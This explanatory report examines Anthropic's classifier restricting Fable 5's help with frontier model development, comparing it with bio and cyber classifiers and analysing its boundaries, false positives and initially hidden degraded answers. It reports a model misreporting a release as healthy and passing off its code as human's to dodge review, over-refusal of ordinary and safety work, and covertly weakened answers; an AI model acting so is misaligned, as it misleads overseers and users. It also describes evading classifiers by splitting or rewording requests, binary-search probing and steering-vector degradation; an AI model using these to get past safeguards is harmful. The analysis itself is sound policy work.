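Howard's rule would also be difficult to enforce. Outsiders can see when Fable refuses a request, but they can't easily see which model Anthropic's own engineers use. The rule would depend on a promise by the company with the most to gain from breaking it, and Anthropic sees the same weakness in relying on its terms of service.

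The top-ranked public model may not be the most capable one. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a system called Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and reserved for internal use. He suggests that Anthropic may be holding it back because it is specialized for internal tasks, is too dangerous to release, or might accelerate others. To follow Howard's rule, Anthropic would have to stop using Model 2 for frontier research and give its competitors access to it.

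## How does the category compare with the biological and cyber classifiers?

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, about a year before it restricted help with frontier model development. It has since explained how it builds such classifiers and published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers block. Much less is public about the frontier-development safeguard, and comparing it with the older categories helps show what evidence is missing.

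### How Anthropic builds a classifier

A classifier begins with a written set of rules for which content to block and which to allow. For example, a rule might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic calls this set of rules the classifier's constitution. It is separate from Claude's constitution, which describes how the main model should behave.

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, a language model then uses the rules to write many example conversations, some forbidden and some allowed. The researchers translate many of these into other languages or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize a subject even when it is disguised. They then train the classifier on the examples. To change what it blocks, they edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

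The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, which could stop an answer partway through. People hired to attack an early version spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most forbidden questions. None found one that drew out as much detail as an unprotected model would give, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers tested an improved version with automated attacks. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

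An attacker can easily mislead a classifier that reads only the answer, for example by asking the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with the names of food flavourings so that the answer looks harmless on its own. Anthropic's 2026 successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore uses a classifier that reads the question and the answer together. Running it on every conversation would take a lot of computing power, so it examines only those flagged by a first check that needs much less, an arrangement also used on Opus 5.

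Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per conversation, the strong one costs 100, and the cheap check passes on 2% of conversations. The average cost is then

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units,

instead of 100. The cheap check can be oversensitive, because its false alarms lead only to a second look. Anthropic reported that its full system cost 40 times less than a baseline that used the strong type of classifier throughout, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Understanding AI also describes the 2026 system as both more reliable and much cheaper.

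The frontier-development classifier probably works similarly, since Anthropic presents it as one of a group of new classifiers for Fable 5. But its public description gives only a few examples of restricted tasks, with no constitution or account of the training data.

### Four groups of cyber requests

Anthropic has published far more detail about cybersecurity. When it made Fable 5 available again worldwide after an interruption, Anthropic explained that its classifiers sort cyber requests into four groups:

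| Group | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
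| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Some prohibited techniques also have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly test whether an attacker could evade their antivirus software. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders. In the high-risk group, the same action may be a crime or a paid service, depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it, and a classifier can't verify that agreement from the conversation.

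Searches for software flaws fall into a high-risk group and a low-risk group. Anthropic aims to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but considers it useful for Fable to find and fix flaws that many models can find. A request that is high-risk today could therefore become low-risk once other models can find the same flaws.

Anthropic applies the same idea to jailbreaks, and has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. One example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak would have been severe if it got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else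 could. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A similar standard for frontier model development would restrict only engineering help that other available models can't provide. Anthropic hasn't described such a standard, but the fallback to an Opus model has a similar effect, because the engineer still gets the help the weaker model can give. If other companies' models become as good as Fable at this work, engineers could get the restricted help elsewhere.

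### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the cyber margin wider than for earlier models, so a cyber request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose, for example, that a million conversations include 100 attempts to do serious harm. A classifier flags 95 of the attempts and 0.5% of the innocent conversations, or about 5,000. With a wider margin, it flags 99 of the attempts and 2% of the innocent conversations, or about 20,000. For each extra attempt it catches, it flags about 3,750 more innocent conversations.

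That may be a good trade if a single success could start an epidemic. It is harder to justify for frontier model development, where success might mean only that a competitor finishes a training system a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic calls the frontier-development classifier narrow, which suggests a small margin. However, in the same section of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic writes that it prioritized robustness and coverage for all the new classifiers to launch sooner, and would improve precision afterwards. It makes no exception for frontier model development.

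### The two biological thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, defines two levels of dangerous ability in biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

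Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident of this. It has treated many earlier models the same way, and all its recent frontier models have classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also added a much broader classifier to Fable 5 because of concerns about CB-2. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but was close to it, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

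An exercise in plant biology gave the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2. Six biologists with doctorates each teamed up with an expert in language models to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours with Mythos 5, two of the generalist teams had produced better and more feasible plans than all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The exercise had only six teams and no comparison group working without the model, so it can't measure the time saved precisely, but it suggests that Mythos 5 made specialist knowledge less important for this task.

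In another test, Mythos 5 had to use experimental data on how well some RNA sequences performed an unnamed function to predict how well others would perform it and to design new ones. Dyno Therapeutics had given the same task to 57 of the strongest people in the American job market for this field. Mythos 5 made better predictions than 90% of them, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

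Anthropic decided against CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and showed poor judgment. It sometimes carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic did not test the designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

The result also depended on the wording of the threshold. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to build new weapons. The current version, which Anthropic was already using in the June system card, requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model would arguably have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

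Outsiders have little chance to check such judgments. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a LessWrong post about Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic gave outside organizations a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, including those from autonomous AI, but disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risk. Outside companies did help test Mythos 5, which is different from reviewing the conclusion Anthropic reached.

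Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this testing method would reveal in advance when a model had become dangerous.

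### The August rewrite of the biology rules

Anthropic said a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

Safe and dangerous biology are difficult to separate. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A malicious user can describe dangerous work as research like this.

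In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked dangerous subjects. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable can now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to Opus 5, even from professional researchers.

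The safeguards became less restrictive again with Fable 5.2. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early tests, the model had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards remain as robust as before. The article gives no figure for frontier model development, so it is unclear whether that classifier has also become more precise.

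### The three categories compared

The table compares what Anthropic has published about each category. An entry of "none found" does not rule out unpublished tests or private arrangements.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Frontier model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | A user makes a biological or chemical weapon | A user attacks computers or the equipment they control | Another developer builds a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
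| Capability threshold | CB-1, treated as reached; CB-2, judged not reached | None found | Automated research, judged not reached; none found for help to other developers |
| Published capability tests | Expert assessments, trials with people, automated virology and sequence-design tests | Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws, including some by the UK AI Security Institute | Small training and kernel tasks, evidence from Anthropic's own work, tests by METR |
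| Published robustness tests | Attacks on earlier versions of the classifiers | Attacks by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and others; a bug bounty | None found |
| Route for vetted users | Life Sciences Verification Program | Cyber Verification Program | None found |
| Fable's response to a flag in the apps | Fallback to Opus 5 | Fallback to Opus 4.8 | Fallback to an Opus model, not currently specified |

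### A restriction below the threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. These fields include AI itself. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, and Anthropic had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The system card gives examples of the model's failings, such as reporting that a software release was healthy without checking properly and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

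Anthropic restricted help with frontier model development before its formal threshold required it to. It did the same with biology, where the broad classifier guards against a level of ability that Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 has not reached.

In biology, the threshold and the classifier address the same harm, so the case for the classifier gets stronger as a model approaches CB-2. In AI research, the threshold measures how much a model can speed up a top-tier team, while the classifier is meant to stop careless developers from catching up. A model well short of the threshold could still help such a developer, and a model past it could make little difference to one that already had a similar model.

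Trials with people could test this more directly. In chemistry, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to the model and three only the internet, and outside experts graded their work. The model gave a significant advantage, though ten people are too few for a precise estimate. No similar trial was found for frontier model development. Such a trial could have teams of engineers build a distributed training system with Fable, with Opus 4.8 or with neither. The difference between the Fable and Opus teams' results would show roughly how much help the restriction withholds.

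The judgment on automated research has become more controversial since June. Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He cites a November METR report estimating that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If METR and Anthropic are measuring the same thing, the central estimate is just below the doubling that Anthropic looked for in June, and the upper end is well above it. The gap between the formal threshold and the decision to restrict this work may therefore be much smaller than it was when Fable 5 came out.

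### Tests of robustness

The system card reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's staff and other outside testers separately tested the cyber safeguards, and describes a bug bounty offering payment to people who find ways around them. Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. After the launch, Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

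The biology classifiers have a longer record, but much of the published evidence covers earlier versions that blocked a narrower range of subjects. That evidence also applies only when the classifier is running. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that would have revealed the problem.

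Anthropic later used a model to search these conversations and found 1,197 that it rated high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were more likely than it had thought.

For frontier model development, the contents of the Fable 5 system card list no robustness test, and none was found elsewhere. Testing matters because an engineer can split the work into small requests that are harder to recognize. A request for a complete distributed training system is easy to identify, but one for a function that copies data between two chips could come from many kinds of project. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2's safeguards look for patterns of misuse across several requests, which could help detect split work, but the article does not specify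 whether they look for frontier model development.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic gave some vetted users trusted access before Fable. It exempted some users from its earlier classifiers after checking by hand whether their organization was legitimate, whether they followed its policies and how well they protected information.

In cybersecurity, Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organizations to roughly 200 in June 2026. Security teams can now apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Claude Enterprise customers outside the program can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security, according to Help Net Security. For biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers more permissive safeguards. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor safety.

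Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the model, names only these two programmes, and no equivalent was found for frontier model development.

If Anthropic created an exemption for this category, the checks it used for its earlier exemptions would be a reasonable start. An applicant's information security bears directly on acceleration risk, because a developer that can't protect its model's weights may lose them to someone more dangerous. Anthropic would also need to know how the applicant tests its models and what safeguards it uses when it releases them. Few companies would want to show a competitor that much, so an independent evaluator might have to run the checks.

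## Where is the line between frontier model development and ordinary machine learning?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has published several descriptions of the work that the frontier-development safeguard covers, and they put the boundary with ordinary machine learning in different places. An engineer who wanted an exemption would first need to know which work is covered.

### Changes in the definition

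Anthropic gave its first definition in the original system card for Fable 5, published on June 9. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reproduces the passage. The safeguard applied to requests aimed at frontier LLM development. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine learning accelerators. Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

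Two days later, Anthropic revised the system card. It kept the examples but changed the reassurance to say that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research. This is a much stronger claim than the first one, which could have been true even if the safeguard had hampered most machine learning researchers, because most programmers never train a language model.

Between the two versions, Anthropic gave a statement to the news site The Register. According to Silicon Canals, the company described the targets as data pipelines for frontier-scale language models and kernels for certain non-standard chips. This is the company's most direct reference to scale.

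The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, as it stood in October, lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. It doesn't mention pretraining, but all these lists give only examples, so the omission doesn't mean Anthropic now allows help with pretraining. The company doesn't specify which chips are non-standard. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are presumably standard, but the status of Google's and Amazon's own AI chips is unclear. Anthropic's stated concern about foreign adversaries suggests it mainly means Chinese chips, such as Huawei's.

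Anthropic's API documentation says the `frontier_llm` category covers requests that could help with the development of competing AI models, but it doesn't name any tasks or chips. By this definition, the category could include help with a small chatbot that is far from the frontier, because the chatbot competes with Claude for customers. It might not include help with a very large model that a university trains purely for research.

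| Description | Examples | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| System card, June | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design | The task |
| Help page, October | Distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | The task and, for kernels, the hardware |
| API documentation, November | None | The purpose of the work |

Anthropic probably wrote these descriptions for different readers and uses the same classifier for all of them. If so, the classifier's unpublished training data determines the boundary. Outside summaries can make the category look even broader. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* introduces the measure as limits on assistance with AI development, a heading that would cover most of the field.

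### Four requests near the boundary

The following requests are invented. The table shows how each would fare if someone applied the published wording literally.

| Request | System card | Help page | API documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student wants code to pretrain a language model with one billion weights on 16 GPUs, to study how models learn grammar | Unclear: a named task, but far from the frontier | Unclear: a small case of distributed training | Outside: the model competes with nobody |
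| A company wants its GPUs to run a finished language model faster | Outside | Outside: the chips are standard | Unclear: depends on the model and on what counts as development |
| A safety researcher wants a tool that records the internal activity of a large model spread over 64 GPUs | Probably outside | Probably outside | Outside, unless a competitor uses it to improve its model |
| An engineer at a rival laboratory wants software for a training cluster of 20,000 chips | Inside | Inside | Inside |

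Only the last request clearly counts as frontier model development under every description. For the student, the answer depends on whether "frontier" refers to the size of the model or to the kind of work. The code may not reveal the size, since a student with 16 chips also needs a pretraining pipeline and distributed training. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a pretraining pipeline consists of a program that loads data and a plan for dividing it among machines, and that distributed training means coordinating several GPUs.

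This is a good objection to a classifier that reacts to basic components, but some requests can still reveal the scale of a project. A cluster of 20,000 chips needs software that keeps training running when chips fail, and careful planning of how data moves between groups of machines. Someone who asks for help with those problems is unlikely to be working with 16 GPUs. The classifier is therefore more likely to recognize a whole frontier-scale system than any one of its parts.

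The company in the second request is working on inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Developers also train models by having them attempt many problems, which requires inference, and rewarding the successful attempts, so faster inference can speed up training too. The task and hardware descriptions don't cover the company, but the purpose description could if the company were training a competing model. On Fable 5.2, the company might get weaker help even without a flag, because the limit Anthropic trained into that model's kernel optimization seems to cover ordinary GPUs too.

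The tool in the third request is for interpretability research, in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. To study a large model, they have to split it across many GPUs and collect results from all of them. The code for this can look much like distributed training code, although the tool doesn't change the model's weights.

Researchers who build open models are an even harder case. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics including Nathan Lambert, who led such work at the research institute AI2. He called the loss of access for his work appalling and described Anthropic as "anti-science". An open laboratory may train language models mainly to learn how training works and to publish the results. But the same project could also help competitors, because anyone can use the finished model in place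 of Claude, and a careless developer can copy the published methods.

### Compute and identity as alternatives

Anthropic could draw the line at an amount of computation instead. Suppose the doctoral student trains the model on 20 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, this takes

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training a model with one trillion weights on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 500,000 times as many as a small training run of about 10²⁰. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would easily separate the two and be simple to explain.

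A limit on computation would be hard to enforce because Anthropic can't see a customer's training run. A user may have no reason to mention the size of the model, and one who knows the limit can give a false figure. Code written and tested on 16 chips may later run on thousands. Large developers also test many ideas on small models before using them on big ones, so the limit would miss much of their research. It would also miss chip design, which involves no training run. And as training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so Anthropic would have to keep lowering the limit.

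If the line depended on who the customer is, Anthropic could restrict only companies that build frontier models and leave universities and safety organizations alone. The student and the interpretability researcher would no longer have to worry about a classifier flagging their code.

However, this works only if customers are honest about who they are. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports, citing the Oxford China Policy Lab, that resellers offer Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price. Anthropic can't easily tell who is using a resold account. A rule based on identity would therefore restrict rivals that sign up under their own names but miss those that hide. Anthropic sees the same weakness in relying on a contract.

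A list of restricted companies would let Anthropic decide who counts as a rival. A young company might not know whether it was on the list. Safety researchers at an established laboratory might be restricted along with their colleagues, unless Anthropic also examined their requests.

Anthropic could avoid some of this by combining the two approaches, keeping the classifier for unknown customers and relaxing it for institutions it has checked. The main drawback would be that independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomes the visible fallback but writes that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

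### Reported misfires

Few people have publicly described a mistaken flag in this category, and the available reports give little detail. The best-known complaint came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. According to The Next Web, the firm accused Fable 5 of degrading its work on GPU inference.

If the safeguard caused this, it reached well beyond Anthropic's examples, none of which mentions inference or ordinary GPUs. But SemiAnalysis complained about the first version of the safeguard, which gave no notice when it acted, so the firm had no message from Anthropic confirming the cause. Language models also sometimes give poor answers without any safeguard, and The Next Web doesn't explain how the firm reached its conclusion.

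A reader who commented under the LessWrong post had better evidence of a flag. Fable visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking and trying to correct the mathematics in a published machine learning preprint, which looks like ordinary academic work. The reader didn't name the category, though frontier model development is the most likely one. The reader also wrote that the quality of the work was high and that only the notice revealed the switch.

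Some criticism that sounds like a report of a misfire is a prediction. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, posted imaginary replies in which Claude refuses to help with AI for cancer research or becomes "a bit dumb" about AI for Alzheimer's disease. The posts, which Goldman quotes, don't describe a particular request. In a real project of this kind, the biology classifier might well intervene first.

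The biology classifier has many more documented mistakes, including one that could also happen to people who train models. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported flags at the start of new Claude Code sessions, even when the only message was "Hello". Silicon Canals doesn't give the cause, but the classifiers read files and stored memory as well as messages, so material from the researcher's project may have triggered the flags.

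An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives after the safeguard became visible, while the company refined its classifiers. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for gaps, whereas a hidden one could be narrower. The examples in the system card stayed the same, but the safeguard probably catches a wider range of requests than before.

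### Safety research and independent evaluation

Much technical safety research involves the same activities as frontier model development. Some researchers change what a model learns during pretraining to make it safer, and others work on post-training or interpretability. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. A day after Fable's launch, the safety researchers the author had spoken to were very reluctant to use the model, and hardly any of them could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

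The visible fallback partly solved this problem, because researchers can now try a request and see which model answers. They still can't plan a long project with confidence, since a new file or a change to the classifier may trigger a flag halfway through.

Such mistakes also work against the safeguard's purpose. If the classifier slows outside safety researchers, careless developers may have fewer good safety methods to adopt. The size of the loss depends on how much better Fable is than Opus at safety research, and we found no published comparison.

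Fable itself may also refuse a safety researcher's request when the classifier doesn't block it, for example because training a deliberately deceptive test model looks harmful. Anthropic's system card covers refusals to assist with safety research separately, in its alignment assessment. These refusals come from the model's training, so Mythos 5 could show the same tendency whichever classifiers Anthropic has switched off. In the API, the model's own refusal arrives as an ordinary answer, without the stop reason that marks a classifier's refusal.

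The classifiers have also complicated independent evaluation, although most of the documented problems involve categories other than frontier model development. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, describes what several organizations found when they tested the model. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable switched to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, after classifiers flagged them for cybersecurity or biology.

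These refusals can change a result substantially. Vals AI, another testing company, ran Fable on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.18% and came second when Opus answered the refused questions, but scored 55.56% and came 94th when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures Fable's own scientific ability, because the first includes Opus's answers and the second counts questions Fable never answered as wrong.

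The article doesn't attribute any of these problems to the frontier-development classifier. That classifier would matter most to anyone testing how much Fable speeds up AI research. An outside team could ask Fable to build a distributed training system and end up measuring Opus instead. The public would then have less independent evidence about the ability that Anthropic uses to justify the safeguard. Evaluators with special access, such as METR before the launch, may avoid this, but they need Anthropic's permission.

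### What "few false positives" can mean

Anthropic expected the hidden version of the safeguard to produce very few mistaken flags, and it still cites low false positives to explain why it charges for refusals in this category. Such statements could be true even if most flags are wrong, as an invented example shows.

Suppose Fable receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with frontier model development. The classifier flags 500 requests, including 90 of the 100 real attempts.

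| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model development | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 410 | 999,490 | 999,900 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier catches 90% of its targets and wrongly flags 410 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, or about 0.04%. But those 410 requests make up 82% of all flags, so most of the notices users see are mistakes.

Both percentages describe the same classifier. They differ because legitimate requests outnumber the real targets by about 10,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones. Any classifier for something so rare would have this problem unless it were extraordinarily precise.

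Anthropic estimated at launch that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every flag had been a mistake, only about 0.03% of legitimate requests would have been wrongly flagged. A low number of false positives is therefore weak evidence that the classifier can distinguish frontier development from ordinary machine learning.

The average also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 2,000 of the legitimate requests come from people who train small language models, build interpretability tools or write code for many GPUs, and that these include 400 of the 410 requests flagged by mistake. The classifier then interrupts 20% of this group's legitimate requests, compared with about one in 100,000 for everyone else. A company could therefore accurately report very few false positives overall while machine learning researchers are constantly interrupted.

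Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* discusses a narrower safety margin, which would affect fewer of these researchers but cause the classifier to miss more of its real targets.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on how well the replacement model does the work. The reader checking the preprint lost little because Opus did the job well, but a researcher with a harder problem might lose days. If Opus is usually almost as good as Fable at this kind of work, though, correct flags don't slow a rival down much either.

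## Why was the safeguard hidden from users at first, and why was that reversed?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, with a frontier-development safeguard that was hidden from users. An engineer who asked for help with a pretraining pipeline would have received a deliberately weakened answer. Anthropic abandoned this design within two days.

### From launch to apology

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard from the start, but on page 13 of a 319-page system card, where few customers would look. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but it left out the hidden one and said users would be informed of every fallback. Someone who read only the post could reasonably conclude that Fable never limited its help without notifying the user.

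Anthropic stated in its system card that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to a different model, as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). In a further passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected the model's behaviour to change very little in other respects and that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". For the people affected, that is hard to reconcile with an answer that Anthropic had deliberately made less effective.

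Protests began within hours. According to Goldman, the critics included both open-source researchers who already objected to Anthropic's closed models and safety experts who usually side with the company. On Wednesday, late in the evening according to Understanding AI, Anthropic told Fortune and Wired that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic's developer account on X then posted a longer explanation, which WinBuzzer (2026) reproduces with the date June 11. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The same day, Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

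Anthropic contrasted the hidden measure in the original passage with its distillation safeguard, which was visible from the beginning. WinBuzzer and some others were therefore wrong to describe the hidden measure as a defence against distillation.

The public had little time to try the visible safeguard before the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until July 1. Most outside experience with the safeguard in its visible form therefore dates from July or later.

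### The traffic estimate

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Together, these figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If 10,000 organizations each sent 100 requests, 0.03% of the traffic would be 300 requests. If all 300 came from the same 10 organizations, Fable would weaken an average of 30 of the 100 answers each one received.

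The real share could be much lower. AI developers probably use Claude more than the average customer, and if the affected organizations sent ten times as many requests as the others, about 3% of their answers would be weaker. Even so, people who build and test models professionally were the most likely to notice.

Nobody outside Anthropic could check the estimate. Mowshowitz reports that many people on X confidently claimed the true rate must be much higher, and because the safeguard was hidden, Anthropic could not easily prove them wrong. The company removed the figure from the revised system card and did not add a new one.

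### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic gave three examples of methods: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It did not disclose which of them it used.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. The server might add an instruction to give only general advice, or remove details from the engineer's question. This takes little work because it requires no training, but it is also the easiest method to expose, since the model may mention the added instruction in its answer or repeat it when a user asks what text it received.

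A steering vector changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some trait. For example, they can run the model on many careful answers and many careless ones, and subtract the averages:

v = (average activations for careless answers) − (average activations for careful answers).

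While the model works on a flagged request, the server adds this direction to the activations h at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the steering strength. At zero the model behaves normally, and larger values make it more careless. The weights don't change, so the server can steer one request and not the next. But a direction seldom corresponds to a single trait, and strong steering can make the model's reasoning incoherent.

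Parameter-efficient fine-tuning makes a small addition to the weights. In its best-known form, low-rank adaptation, engineers leave a table of weights W as it is and train two much narrower tables, B and A. They then add the product of the two:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. Anthropic could have trained such an addition to make Fable worse at building training systems, and switched it on only for flagged requests. This takes more preparation than the other methods, but gives more control over which abilities get worse.

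A fallback also gives the engineer a weaker answer, but Opus 4.8 answers at its full strength, and the engineer can see its name on the answer and know roughly what to expect. An engineer who received a weakened answer from Fable would have trusted it as much as any other answer from Fable.

### The case for hiding it

Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard, which Willison reproduces, is that visible blocks let people learn what the classifier catches. Anyone can send a request, see whether a notice appears, change the wording and try again. Mowshowitz calls this giving everyone "an oracle" for the classifier.

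Suppose one passage in a 64-passage document triggers the flag. An engineer could find it by sending half of the document, checking whether the notice appears, and then repeating the test on half of whichever part contains the passage. Six requests are enough, since 2⁶ = 64. The search would be messier with real classifiers because they consider the whole conversation, but every notice would still reveal something about what triggers the flag.

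People have more reason to disguise a request if they know that a classifier flagged their last one, so a visible classifier has to recognize disguised requests as well as obvious ones. Such a classifier takes time to build and also flags more innocent requests that resemble disguised ones. A hidden classifier can focus on the obvious requests, and Anthropic said the hidden design also let it release Fable sooner.

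Some users soon posted their own tricks. One claimed that Fable helped with his interpretability research as long as he kept writing "for safety reasons" and never used the word "improve". Mowshowitz, who quotes the post, presumes such claims were mostly jokes or guesses, but thinks people with bad intentions could use the same approach.

The secrecy was only partial, however. Anthropic had published the existence of the safeguard and its main subjects, so a rival knew what to look for and could compare how Fable answered obvious and disguised versions of similar tasks. Suppose Fable normally solves 60% of these tasks, and 50% when the safeguard is active. A tester would need nearly 400 tasks of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. A company that trains frontier models can afford such a test, but a doctoral student probably can't.

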